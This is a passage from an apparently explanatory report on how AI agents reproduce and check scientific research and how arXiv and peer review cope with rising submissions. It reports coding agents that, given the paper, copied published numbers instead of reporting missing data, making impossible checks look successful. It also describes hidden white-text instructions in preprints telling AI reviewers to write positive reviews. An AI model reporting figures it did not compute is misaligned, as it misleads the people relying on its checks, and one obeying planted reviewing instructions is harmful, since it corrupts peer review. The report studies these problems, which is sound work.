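The published numbers may have been in the models' training text, so the researchers checked in three ways whether the models were recalling them. First, they compared scores on papers published before and after each model's training cut-off. Claude Code scored 93.3% on the older papers and 96.2% on the newer ones, and Codex's scores were also nearly equal. This is somewhat reassuring, but only eight of the 54 papers came out after Claude's cut-off.

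Second, they asked the agents to guess each paper's title, authors, journal and year from the anonymised files. Claude Code got all four right for 11.1% of the papers and Codex for none, so the agents were unlikely to be reciting the results of most of the papers from memory.

In the third check, the researchers gave both agents the social science part of *CORE-Bench* (2024), an older set of reproduction tasks whose files normally show the papers' titles and authors. Both agents scored 100% with this information visible, but when it was removed, Claude Code fell to 88.9% and Codex to 76.5%. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that the titles and names let agents retrieve or infer answers without doing the analysis. Removing them may also have made the code harder to run, since Codex's failure rate rose from zero to 16.7%. In either case, a score on named papers overstates how well an agent reproduces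 results, and journal submissions would normally be named.

### When the agent can read the paper

A human checker would have the paper open, so the researchers repeated the test with the published PDF in each package. In another version, they kept the PDF and told the agents to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to the paper's.

| What the agent received | Claude Code, all questions | Claude Code, missing data | Codex, all questions | Codex, missing data |
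|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 93.4% | 100% | 62.1% | 100% |
| Data, code and paper | 94.5% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 90.0% |
| Data, code, paper and the prompt | 94.1% | 70.0% | 74.1% | 60.0% |

When Claude Code had access to the paper, it no longer reliably reported missing data. It did so in only 19 of 30 attempts (63.3%), from ten questions run three times each. In the others, it gave the number printed in the paper, which is a serious mistake because it makes an impossible check look successful. With so few attempts, the exact rate is uncertain.

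The prompt about alternative approaches clearly hurt Codex, whose score on missing data fell from 90.0% to 60.0%. The evidence that it hurt Claude Code is weaker than Alizadeh and colleagues suggest. They compare the 70.0% Claude Code scored with both the PDF and the prompt to the 100% it scored without the PDF, but its score was already down to 63.3% with the PDF alone, so this test detected no further harm from the prompt.

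The gains in the other columns are hard to interpret. The correct answer to every numerical question is the published number, so an agent that copies it from the PDF scores the same as one that computes it. Codex's rise from 62.1% to 74.1% could come from persistence, as the researchers suggest, since it gave up on far fewer questions, but some of it could also come from copying.

The practical remedy is to hide the published results from the agent that runs the code and have a simple program compare them with the agent's output. A checker can also require evidence that the agent recomputed the results. Baek (2026) observes in *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* that reproduction agents often supply no executable proof of this. Baek's agent, Artisan, has to write code that regenerates the table, and a person can then read and run that code.

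### Earlier tests with the code supplied

Agents were far worse at this two years ago. On the hardest level of CORE-Bench, an agent has to install the software and run the code with little guidance. The best agent in 2024, which used GPT-4o, completed 19% of those tasks, and a later evaluation with Claude Opus 4.1 reached 51.1%. Claude Code's 88.9% without names comes from only 28 social science papers, while the older scores also cover computer science and medicine, so the three scores aren't strictly comparable, but they still indicate a very large improvement.

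CORE-Bench is a best case because it draws on a website that requires authors to deposit a working software environment with their code, which removes most problems with folders and versions.

REPRO-Bench (2025) comes closer to an editor's question, because the agent has to grade the reproducibility of 112 social science papers from 1 to 4, and some of them reproduce badly. The best agent graded 36.6% correctly. Alizadeh and colleagues don't report a score for current coding agents on this benchmark. *PaperRepro* (2026), a later system for the same task, addresses one reason agents grade inaccurately, which is that they concentrate on running the scripts and neglect to capture the results.

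### Rebuilding a result from the methods section

Kohler and colleagues set a harder task. They gave agents the original data and a description of the methods, but no code, results or paper, and asked them to write the analysis. An LLM extracted the description from each paper and copied the paper's tables with every number blanked out. The agents filled in the blanks, and a program compared each cell with the original. In early versions, the agents could see the results and often copied them.

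People had fully reproduced all 48 papers, which were in economics and political science, so it was possible to get the correct numbers. The agents used Python, but none of the original code was written in it.

More than 40% of the coefficients that the strongest agents produced matched the published values exactly after rounding. The best combination, GPT-5.4 in the open-source scaffold OpenCode, got the direction of the effect right for 91% of the coefficients it produced, compared with 68% for always guessing that an effect is positive. It left out 14% of the coefficients, and counting those as misses would lower the 91% to about 78%.

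More than 80% of its coefficients were also within 1.96 standard errors of the original, a range usually used to allow for chance differences between samples. This standard is generous here, because both analyses use the same data and should agree exactly.

Whole tables and papers were harder to reproduce. Kohler and colleagues graded each cell, with an A for a difference under 2% and a B for one under 20%, and averaged the grades. The best agents earned an A on only about a quarter of the tables and a fifth of the papers. About 60% of tables and papers earned an A or a B.

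The agents' results also varied between runs. When Claude Code and Codex each attempted to reproduce 20 papers more than once, between 25% and 32% of the paired coefficients from different runs were more than 1.96 standard errors apart. A single failed attempt to reproduce a result is therefore poor evidence against the paper.

### Agent error or vague paper?

A mismatch can come from the agent or from a paper that doesn't explain what its authors did. One paper didn't disclose how its data recorded political parties. Claude Code wrongly assumed that code 100 meant Democrats, which led to an error in its results, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly assumed 200. Another paper gave an F-statistic without naming the type, and the agent that used its software's default got a different number.

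Kohler and colleagues had an LLM trace each discrepancy to its source. It traced the largest share to papers that described their methods incompletely or wrongly, and the next largest to the agents. It attributed some of the rest to missing data and faulty extraction of the methods.

The exact split between sources is unreliable. Human auditors confirmed 49 of the 53 discrepancies they checked, but agreed with the LLM about the source in only 33 of those 49. Two people who labelled the same 27 cases agreed on the source in 13. In a set of 334 discrepancies, GPT-5.4 attributed 32.6% to the agent, while Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 44.6% to it. Vague descriptions are clearly a common cause, but whether they are the main one depends on the labeller.

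The researchers conclude that the code should be the authoritative record of what authors did, and that agents could look for places where the paper and the code differ. Authors could run that check before submitting, when it is easy to add a missing sentence about party codes.

Agents also do poorly in other fields when they have to build the computation themselves. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten agent configurations could turn published claims from 12 research areas into working computations. The best one fully reproduced 13 of the 93 tasks, although it earned 59.08% of the available partial credit. For 71 of the tasks, no configuration achieved a full reproduction. The agents often built plausible models and ran the simulations, but were weakest at validating the result. *PRBench* (2026), a set of 30 physics tasks from Peking University, found a similar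 gap between understanding a paper and carrying out its calculations accurately.

### An agent that objected to two physics papers in five

Computational physics suits this kind of check because its results come from calculations on known materials, which a checker can redo without anyone's dataset. Huang (2026), in *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 two to four hours to read each of 111 published papers, plan and run the calculations, and compare the results. The papers all used Quantum ESPRESSO, a free program that calculates the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. The agent reproduced 75.8% of 571 published values to within 5%. This rate is much higher than the one in *PAPERBENCHX*, partly because it covers only the claims that the agent judged feasible in the time.

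The agent raised 88 substantive concerns about 47 of the papers (42%), although its instructions did not ask for criticism. One convincing objection concerned the gap between two energy levels in tungsten disulphide, which the agent calculated as 429 units where the paper had 571. Experiments give 400 to 410, and the agent's value for a closely related material matched the same paper's within 2%.

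Huang classified the concerns alone, with help from software, and does not say how many other physicists have confirmed. The 42% is therefore the rate at which the agent objected, and nobody yet knows how many of those objections are right. Huang labelled only 21 of the 88 as errors in the paper. The others include biases, omissions, missing corrections and cases where the agent's calculation was better than the original. Repeat runs are another reason for caution, because two machines that independently checked the same 12 papers raised the same kind of substantive concern on five.

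Huang reports that 85 of the 88 concerns appeared only after the agent had run a calculation, and concludes that such criticism comes more from reproducing a paper than from reading it. Separate LLM judges put the share at 71.6%, because the agent had often noticed the problem while reading and used the calculation only to measure it. The sample would favour calculation anyway, since peer reviewers had already read these papers and removed many of the errors that reading can catch.

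In a deeper test on one paper about very small transistors, the agent wrote a six-page critique. It pointed out that the paper assumed no electrical resistance at the contacts, and calculated that the shortest device would miss its claimed performance with any realistic resistance. The 21 concerns in the published peer review did not include this problem. Preparing the software for the test took a person and an agent about a week.

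The critique itself contained a mistake. The agent had drawn a straight line through three calculated vibration frequencies and extended it to a negative value, which would normally suggest an unstable crystal. A reviewer of Huang's paper noticed the misinterpretation just by reading it. Running a calculation protects against invented numbers, but someone still has to interpret them.

### Conferences that already use agents

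The best-documented uses of agents as official checkers are at machine-learning conferences. STAI-X 2026 checked all 36 of its accepted papers before publication and would not publish a paper with unresolved problems. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) describe the process in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*. Authors filled in a checklist for every table and figure, giving the command that produces it, the expected running time and anything the code can't reproduce. An agent then had up to 30 minutes to check each of 133 results, and a second agent reviewed its findings.

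The agent failed to produce fresh output for 85 of the 133 results. For 68 of these, it judged that the authors had nothing to fix, for instance because the full experiment took too long or the authors had said they couldn't share the data. It judged that the other 17 needed a correction or an explanation, along with three results where the code had run successfully.

Human reviewers approved these 20 requests, which concerned ten papers. The problems included missing code, programs that crashed and code that didn't match the paper. The authors repaired or clarified their materials, and reviewers closed all 20 requests, although some results had not been fully reproduced.

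With the authors' completed checklists, the agent judged that 58.1% of results in the ten papers with problems needed something from the authors, compared with 71.8% when the checklists were blank. The checklists presumably avoided some unnecessary work, but they could also let authors persuade the agent to overlook real faults. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier test in which rewording the authors' checklist answers improved evaluations of unchanged manuscripts.

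In a much larger effort with less human control, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the website AlphaXiv invited people to use coding agents to reproduce papers from ICML 2026, one of the main machine-learning conferences. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found that 266 papers (12%) were fully reproduced and that 23% had at least one false or contested claim. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers.

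The 12% is not an estimate of how many papers are sound. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the guide for the participating agents, notes that many AI papers come without code, and some teams ran only small versions of the experiments. Dong and colleagues report that the organisers withdrew one finding that a paper was wrong, because the rerun had compared running times in different units. A public verdict of "not reproducible" can hurt an author, so organisers should let authors respond before publishing one.

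### Errors that a rerun repeats

A successful rerun shows only that the data and code produce the published number. It shows even less if the script just formats saved numbers as a table, without repeating the experiment that produced them.

Rerunning an analysis repeats its mistakes. An agent that reruns the earlier income script, which counted refusals as earnings of almost a million, will get the same false gap every time. Rebuilding the analysis from the methods text would be more likely to expose the mistake, because a fresh script might drop the refusals and find no gap, though it could also make the same mistake.

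A flawed study design is harder to detect. If the butterfly team visited its northern sites only in warm weeks, the counts are misleading however they are analysed. Rerunning the code also doesn't catch fabricated data, because a script averages invented numbers the same way it averages real ones. Successfully rerunning the code would not have settled MIT's doubts about the materials-discovery study it disowned.

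Reproduction also can't show whether a result holds in new data. Replication tests that, and agents have made less progress on it. Alizadeh and colleagues' ReplicatorBench tests models on 19 studies that experts had already tried to replicate. Models were reasonably good at extracting information from the papers but much worse at the stages that required reasoning about evidence and methods.

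## Who checks AI-assisted research, and can checking keep pace?

The scientist who asked for an AI-assisted result is the first person who can check it, followed by preprint server moderators, journal editors and peer reviewers, most of them unpaid. With AI research assistants, ideas, code and drafts take much less work to produce, but the people who check them have no more time than they had in 2022.

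### What a true finding costs

Suppose that a share *p* of an assistant's suggestions is true and that testing each one costs *c*. A scientist has to test 1/*p* suggestions on average to find a true one, so each true finding costs about *c*/*p*. If coming up with each suggestion costs *g*, the total is (*g* + *c*)/*p*.

In the invented figures below, a scientist spends $1,000 of working time on each idea, and an assistant's ideas are free.

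| Source of ideas | Cost of one test | Share true | Cost per true finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | $10,000 | 20% | $55,000 |
| Assistant, equally good ideas | $10,000 | 20% | $50,000 |
| Assistant, half as good | $10,000 | 10% | $100,000 |
| Scientist | $10 | 20% | $5,050 |
| Assistant, much worse ideas | $10 | 1% | $1,000 |

When a test costs $10,000, free ideas from an assistant cut the cost of finding a true one by only 9%, even if they are as good as the scientist's own. If fewer than about 18% of them are true, they save nothing. When a test costs $10, the assistant saves money even if 99 of its 100 ideas are wrong. The Claude agents that beat 28 researchers at fixing small LLMs were in this second situation, since each attempt took them about half an hour.

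Real tests also make mistakes. Suppose a test detects 80% of true ideas and wrongly supports 5% of false ones. If 20% of the ideas are true, testing 100 of them gives, on average, 16 correct positives and four false ones. If only 2% are true, it gives 1.6 correct positives and 4.9 false ones, so about three in four positives are wrong and every positive needs a further check.

Screening out bad ideas before testing can save more money than getting ideas for free. Suppose a scientist spends $200 of time looking into each of the half-as-good ideas, and rejects half of the false ones and none of the true ones. The cost per true finding falls from $100,000 to $57,000, still slightly more than with the scientist's own ideas. The assumed screening accuracy may be optimistic, since neither experts nor LLMs have been good at predicting which untested ideas will work.

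The formula also puts the best-known success of Google's Co-Scientist in perspective. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the system's top hypothesis about virus tails would have saved José Penadés's team years. It might have, but the team would still have needed to do the experiments that showed it was right. The system could impress people within two days because the laboratory had already done those experiments.

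In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found signs that this is now a common problem. Respondents to the survey of 637 scientists reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. AI sped up computational work, so the delays moved to physical experiments and validation. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, in Scientific American, highlights the same result. A backlog is mainly harmful when a laboratory can't tell which of its untested ideas are best.

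### How long checking takes

Survey respondents who saved time with AI estimated that they saved just under seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). Nearly half of them spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output, and a quarter of the average saving is about an hour and three quarters a week. By these estimates, checking takes up some of the time saved but not all of it, though they leave out the time that reviewers and readers spend later.

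No study seems to have measured how long scientists spend checking AI output. The closest evidence is from Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, who analyzed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. After about a third of requests, on average, scientists asked the model to clarify, check or revise its answer. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise.

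The one-third figure is at best a rough guide to how much scientists check. Some of those follow-ups must be requests for a shorter paragraph, and the logs can't record a scientist opening the cited paper or rerunning the script. All three researchers work for OpenAI or did so on contract.

Researchers have observed programmers more closely. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the 2025 trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down, and recorded many of their screens. On AI-assisted tasks, developers spent roughly 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what the AI had written. METR's 2026 follow-up couldn't give a reliable estimate of how AI affected developers' speed, partly because many no longer wanted to submit tasks they might have to do without AI. Programmers usually know what their program should do, but scientists often write code to find out something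 they don't know, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, so they can't judge the result just by looking at it.

Checking AI-assisted research sometimes takes longer than producing it. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes how researchers used LLMs to find a counterexample in the theory of AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. They report that reviewing the argument took longer than producing it with the models, mainly because the models' write-ups had gaps and ambiguities. They had also asked models to criticise the solution, and those responses alone took 12 and a half hours. The criticism reduced false claims but didn't catch every error. This is a single, very demanding case from mathematics, so it's weak evidence of how long it takes to check something like a plotting script.

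### Verification debt

A scientist who can't check everything at once will put some of it off. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) defines verification debt as the validation work still needed before anyone can rely on a claim, method or result. A claim with verification debt may well be true, but nobody has yet established a good enough reason to rely on it.

The debt starts only when a later claim or decision depends on the unchecked one. Suppose an assistant tells the butterfly team that a certain thistle flowers in March throughout the study region. The team can record this as a possibility and leave it unchecked for a year at no risk. It takes on the debt when it uses the claim to choose its sites and counting weeks.

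Suppose that checking the flowering dates takes one day, and that there is a 10% chance they are wrong. If they are, the team will waste 40 days of fieldwork, so skipping the check wastes four days on average. The check is therefore worth doing before the season starts. But until the team has planned something around the thistle, skipping the check wastes no time.

Celik and Al-Hashimi give two reasons why scientists fall behind in checking AI output. An LLM answers in moments, while an expert may need days to read the sources or repeat a calculation. Checking the answer may also take more knowledge or attention than the user has. The length of an answer is a poor guide to how long it takes to check, because a short reply can contain one assumption that takes days to investigate, while an expert may quickly check a long summary of a familiar topic. A doctoral student may need days to check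 a claim that a specialist can assess in minutes.

Their remedy is a map of the project that links each claim to its sources, assumptions and tests, and records who checked it and when. If an assumption turns out to be wrong, the team can follow the links to everything that depends on it. At points they call decision gates, a named person has to clear the debt or explicitly accept it. In *The Socratic PAUSE* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026), the gates are choosing a hypothesis, testing a method, turning a result into a claim, and putting that claim into a paper, proposal or thesis. The researcher pauses at each gate to examine the claim's assumptions and evidence, then records a decision to accept, revise, reject or defer it.

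Much of this resembles a good laboratory notebook, but keeping the map takes time that researchers lack. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest that agents could fill in most of it, but then somebody has to check it. They also outline how researchers could evaluate the pause. Until someone does, the case for it rests on indirect evidence, such as experiments in which people relied less on a wrong AI recommendation when they had to think before accepting it.

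### Illusions of understanding

A scientist who feels sure of a result may see no reason to check it. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argued that AI tools could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less, without realizing it.

Messeri and Crockett described three illusions. Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do because a tool has given them a good prediction or a fluent explanation. They may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those the tools can test. They may also treat a tool as objective, although it reflects the views in its training data and those of the people who built it. Messeri and Crockett thought the danger was greatest when a whole field adopts the same tools,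 because few people who work differently remain who might notice what is missing.

Most of the evidence since then is indirect and concerns the first illusion. O'Brien and colleagues and Celik and Al-Hashimi both cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which people with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. This is a correlation between two self-reports. Celik and Al-Hashimi also cite experiments on advice about personal relationships, in which agreeable AI replies made people more convinced that they were right. Although those experiments weren't about science, the same could happen to a researcher who offers a tentative idea, gets back an elaborate version of it, and treats the elaboration as support.

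To show that people have an illusion of understanding, a study has to measure both how well they think they understand something and how well they actually do. The programming trial that quizzed people on their code measured only actual understanding, and O'Brien and colleagues measured only confidence. Messeri and Crockett's argument therefore remains plausible but largely untested among working scientists.

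In mathematics, by contrast, people have recently faced a result they know they don't understand. In late 2026, less than three months after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis appeared as about 17 million lines of Lean code. Celik and Al-Hashimi report that independent researchers found a computer could check the code within hours, but these researchers expect that people may need years to understand it. Checking has kept pace in this case while understanding has fallen behind, a gap that is harder to notice when an assistant has written a clear two-page summary.

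### The load on arXiv's moderators

When scientists don't check papers properly, the checking falls to others. On arXiv, volunteers look at each submission before it appears. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives the server's monthly figures.

| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, about one for every four or five papers.

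arXiv doesn't publish the time that moderators spend on a paper, so the following numbers are assumptions. At five minutes per submission, September 2024 would have needed about 1,700 hours of moderation and September 2026 about 3,400. If each volunteer gives three hours a week, arXiv would have needed roughly 130 volunteers in 2024 and 260 two years later. At ten minutes each, the tickets would add another 1,500 hours, which is about ten full-time jobs.

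A small shortfall in moderating capacity can cause long delays. arXiv received about 1,345 papers per day in September 2026. If moderators could handle 1,300, the queue would grow by 45 papers a day. A new paper would wait about one extra day after a month and nearly 13 extra days after a year. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that good papers can wait days or weeks because a fairly small share of authors submits many poor ones.

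AI isn't the only cause of the growth, since submissions were already rising steadily. Gault reports that arXiv's staff see more thin papers, more studies split into several papers, and more dense papers written by AI. These are impressions, because arXiv has not published a count of each kind. Estimates based on the wording of papers suggest that LLM users posted between 7% and 25% more papers in 2023 and early 2024, far too small an increase to double the total. Either later tools have had a much larger effect, or many of the new papers come from people who hadn't posted before.

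### Four new rules in a year

arXiv has responded with a series of restrictions. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. Its reason was that generative AI had made papers without new results quick and easy to write. This moved the cost of checking such papers to journals and conferences.

In January 2026 arXiv stopped accepting a university email address as sufficient proof that a new author was a genuine researcher. New authors now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author, who takes on part of the screening. This probably keeps out some spam, but it may also keep out people with no contacts in their field, including some for whom LLMs were supposed to make publishing easier by helping with their English.

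The third rule, from May 2026, bans authors for one year if their papers contain unchecked LLM output. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, set the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence" (CERN Courier, 2026). Examples are references to papers that don't exist and messages the model left for the author, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers.

This threshold protects honest authors from unreliable detectors, but it misses anyone who deletes the model's note and checks the reference list, however weak the research is. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). They had some reason for doubt, since most hallucinated references had been getting past arXiv's moderators.

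Since 1 October 2026, each person may submit up to two new papers to arXiv per calendar month and have up to three active submissions at a time. Moderators could always limit individual authors, but now the limit applies to everyone. Boboris calls the policy a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

### Does the cap work?

In October, the first month of the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, and the daily average rose by only about 1%. One month is too short to tell whether the cap slowed the growth, but submissions didn't fall.

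A limit of two papers a month allows one submitter 24 a year, while the established arXiv authors studied by Kusumegi and colleagues averaged 2.38 in 2022. The cap also applies only to the person who submits, so a team of five can post ten papers a month by taking turns.

The cell biologist Avasthi (2026) argues against arXiv's submission cap in a blog post, which she says Claude organised from her notes and she then revised. She argues that a paper mill can rotate submitters, while a laboratory that finishes three papers at once, or a student posting thesis chapters, has to wait. Rejected papers also count towards the cap, which discourages authors from submitting anything unusual. She thinks that if a small share of authors causes the trouble, as Dietterich says, arXiv should aim its remedy at them. Submissions to arXiv's AI category rose more than sixfold in two years, while other categories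 roughly doubled, but the cap treats all categories alike.

More fundamentally, Avasthi objects to the pace that the cap assumes. A scientist whose agents run analyses overnight may get from one question to the next in days, and she wants such people to share small, unfinished results, including failures. arXiv wants complete, polished papers. A server for unfinished results would be useful, but each submission would still take a moderator a few minutes unless arXiv stopped having people look at every one.

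She proposes that authors attach their raw data, code and version histories, and that software check whether the statistics can be recomputed and the figures match the data. Well-documented papers would go through quickly, and the others would wait for a person to check them. This suits computational work, but pure mathematicians and theoretical physicists, who submit a great many papers to arXiv, may have no data to attach.

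Avasthi is right that the cap is poorly targeted, and arXiv more or less concedes this by calling it a stopgap. But the tools she wants would take time to build, and moderators had 40,000 papers to deal with in the meantime. Setting a higher limit for authors with a record of accepted papers, and a lower one after several rejections, would have met most of her objections with little downside.

### What peer reviewers catch

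Peer reviewers were missing most errors long before chatbots. Fiona Godlee and colleagues put eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to reviewers for a medical journal, who found two on average (*Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, 1998). Schroter and colleagues put nine major errors into each of three papers. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 errors per paper, and training helped very little (*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, 2008).

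If three reviewers each find 30% of the errors independently, all three miss 34% of them (0.7³). The actual share is probably higher, because reviewers tend to overlook the same things. Journal review let many errors through even before AI, and it worked partly because writing a plausible paper took months. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) describes that effort as a rough filter in its own right.

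Reviewers also have more to read. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026) reports that submissions to the main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, and that the conference needed more than 20,000 reviewers. Assuming four reviews per paper and four hours per review, the 2025 round would have taken about 345,000 hours. The load extends beyond computer science. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) notes that formulaic papers that mine public health databases add little but still take up reviewers' time.

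Some reviewers have AI write their reviews. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. The estimate came from Pangram, a company that sells a detector of AI-written text. Detecting such text doesn't show whether the reviewer read the paper and used a chatbot only to write up their notes. If the figure is right and AI-written reviews fall on papers at random, 61% of papers with four reviews would get at least one, and about 20% would get two or more.

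AI can also help reviewers without replacing them. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial at the 2025 ICLR conference. An LLM system read reviews and sent some reviewers private suggestions, for instance where a comment was vague or the paper had already answered it. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% updated their reviews. Updated reviews were 80 words longer on average, and researchers who didn't know which version was which found them more informative.

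The trial covered about 20,000 reviews, which makes it far more convincing than most evidence on AI in peer review. It shows that reviews became clearer and more specific, but not whether reviewers caught more errors. Testing that would require planted errors like those in the medical studies.

### How easily AI reviewers go wrong

Authors can manipulate AI reviewers with text that human readers can't see. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 arXiv preprints with hidden instructions, such as white text on a white page, that told AI reviewers to give a positive review. Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this method in *Are We There Yet?* and found that hidden text could control much of what an LLM wrote about a paper. They estimated that if authors manipulated 5% of reviews, 12% of the papers in the top 30% could drop out of that group.

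Journals can remove hidden text fairly easily, but weak papers that read well are harder to deal with. At an ICLR workshop, human reviewers scored one of the papers written by the second version of the AI Scientist above the average acceptance threshold. Ma takes this as evidence that checking is now the bottleneck. The result supports that claim only a little, because it was one paper and workshops have lower standards than the main conference.

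AI reviewers also missed most serious errors in one test. Zong and Zhang cite *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which tested LLMs on 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported were among the known errors. Some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had recorded, but an editor would have had to check each one to find out.

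The 21.1% rate is not far below the rate at which people caught planted errors, though the two kinds of error differ. These tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and current models are much stronger. Late-2026 models are good at spotting wrong citations when given the source, and agents can now rerun many papers' code. AI reviewers are therefore probably much better at finding errors now. They may not have improved as much at resisting manipulation, because authors can use the same models to test versions of a paper until one gets a good review.

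### "Slower, worse, and more expensive"

In a July 2026 editorial, *AI in scientific publishing*, *Science* editor-in-chief Holden Thorp argues that publishers must have people rigorously check AI-generated papers to keep the scientific record sound, and that this takes more human effort than before. The subtitle, "Slower, worse, and more expensive", reverses a NASA administrator's 1990s slogan that new technology should make things faster, better and cheaper. Thorp compares the result to the factory methods of the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, which he says exhausted workers and moved knowledge and decisions to their managers.

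The arXiv figures support two of his three adjectives. Good papers wait longer, and volunteers and staff do more work in total. Whether the third, "worse", is right depends on how many bad papers get through, since a journal that puts more work into checking might publish better papers.

Avasthi's post was about arXiv and wasn't a reply to Thorp, but it states the opposite view well. She thinks publishing gets slower because institutions insist that people read everything, and that institutions should use the technology that caused the surge to deal with it. She also thinks machines already check a paper's coherence better than tired volunteers do.

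Thorp and Avasthi can both be right about different parts of the work. Suppose submissions double and a tool can safely clear 40% of them without a person. People then have to check 1.2 times as many papers as before, so Thorp is right about the total workload even though the tool works well. If the tool can clear 60%, people check 0.8 times as many, and Avasthi is right. The tool has to clear at least half to keep a doubling from adding to people's workload. Software can already settle whether a reference exists or whether the statistics match the data. The papers left over will be the hard ones, and each will take longer to check than the old average.

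Journals like *Science* are also unusual. They reject most submissions, and their reputation depends on the papers they accept, so they need human checks. Preprint servers give readers much less assurance about quality and can leave more of the checking to software.

### Who should pay for checking?

Ma, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, wants authors to do more of the work of checking. Authors know which evidence supports which claim and which assumptions each step needs, but a paper's prose doesn't make these connections explicit, so every reviewer has to work them out again. He proposes that authors also submit a "blueprint", a diagram whose parts are claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, joined by links such as "supports" or "contradicts". A reviewer could then examine one link at a time. He has built a prototype modelled on a tool that mathematicians use to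 split a long proof into pieces for Lean.

The argument depends on how many people use the blueprint. If it takes the author six hours and saves three reviewers an hour each, it takes more time than it saves, though it may still be worthwhile if reviewers' time is scarcer than the author's. If ten later readers also save half an hour each, the total saving is eight hours, more than the author spent, but many papers never have ten readers that careful.

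Ma also argues that better AI won't solve the problem alone. Paper mills and careless authors can keep using poor systems. A better generator also lets one person produce many more papers, while somebody has to apply a better checker to each one. His first point is strong. The second is weaker because agents can also check thousands of papers at once, and formal proofs show that checking a result can take much less work than discovering it.

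The most serious difficulty with blueprints is that a chatbot that can write a plausible paper can also produce a plausible diagram of it, so the extra work no longer deters anyone. Similarly, in Duede and colleagues' model, requiring extra work makes papers more thorough only if the work takes authors time. A false diagram may still be easier to expose than false prose, because each link is a definite claim, so blueprints could help checkers even if they don't deter anyone.

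Zong and Zhang, of Johns Hopkins University, would rather use the checking that researchers already do. Someone who builds on a paper may test its code or work through a proof, but usually tells nobody. They propose a shared system in which researchers record such checks against a specific claim in a specific version of the paper. Entries would have eight levels, from noting that a paper is relevant to a topic, through running the code and reproducing the analysis, to replication with new data and successful use. The levels would prevent a hundred casual endorsements from outweighing one careful audit. Contributors would give their own judgement before seeing anyone else's, because people tend to follow the crowd.

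The system would also direct checkers towards neglected claims. For each claim and possible checker, it would multiply six factors and divide by the expected effort. The factors are the checker's competence, how uncertain the claim is, how much depends on it, how neglected it is, how independent the checker is, and how much the check would add. If each factor runs from 0 to 1, an obscure claim might get 0.8, 0.9, 0.5, 0.9, 1 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.26, and take ten hours to check. A famous claim that others have already reproduced might get 0.8, 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 1 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.003, and take two hours. The obscure claim would score 18 times higher, even though less depends on it and it takes longer to check.

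Nobody knows these factors in advance, and Zong and Zhang offer the score only as a starting point for pilot projects. They admit that people could flood the system with low-value papers, and that even the label "unverified" might make a bad paper seem more respectable. Another problem is that researchers keep their checks to themselves, mostly because writing them up takes time and brings them no credit. Zong and Zhang propose making the records citable, but that helps only if hiring and promotion committees start counting them.

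## Is published science becoming narrower or less reliable?

If reviewers can't keep up with submissions, more weak papers will probably be published. AI could also narrow the literature by drawing scientists towards questions that suit the tools. Researchers have looked for narrowing by comparing the topics of millions of papers, but they have much less direct evidence on whether published findings have become less reliable.

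### Papers that use AI cover less ground

The main evidence for narrowing is the analysis of 41 million papers mentioned earlier, which *Nature* published in January 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared papers that used AI methods with papers that didn't. The data cover biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology from 1980 to 2025.

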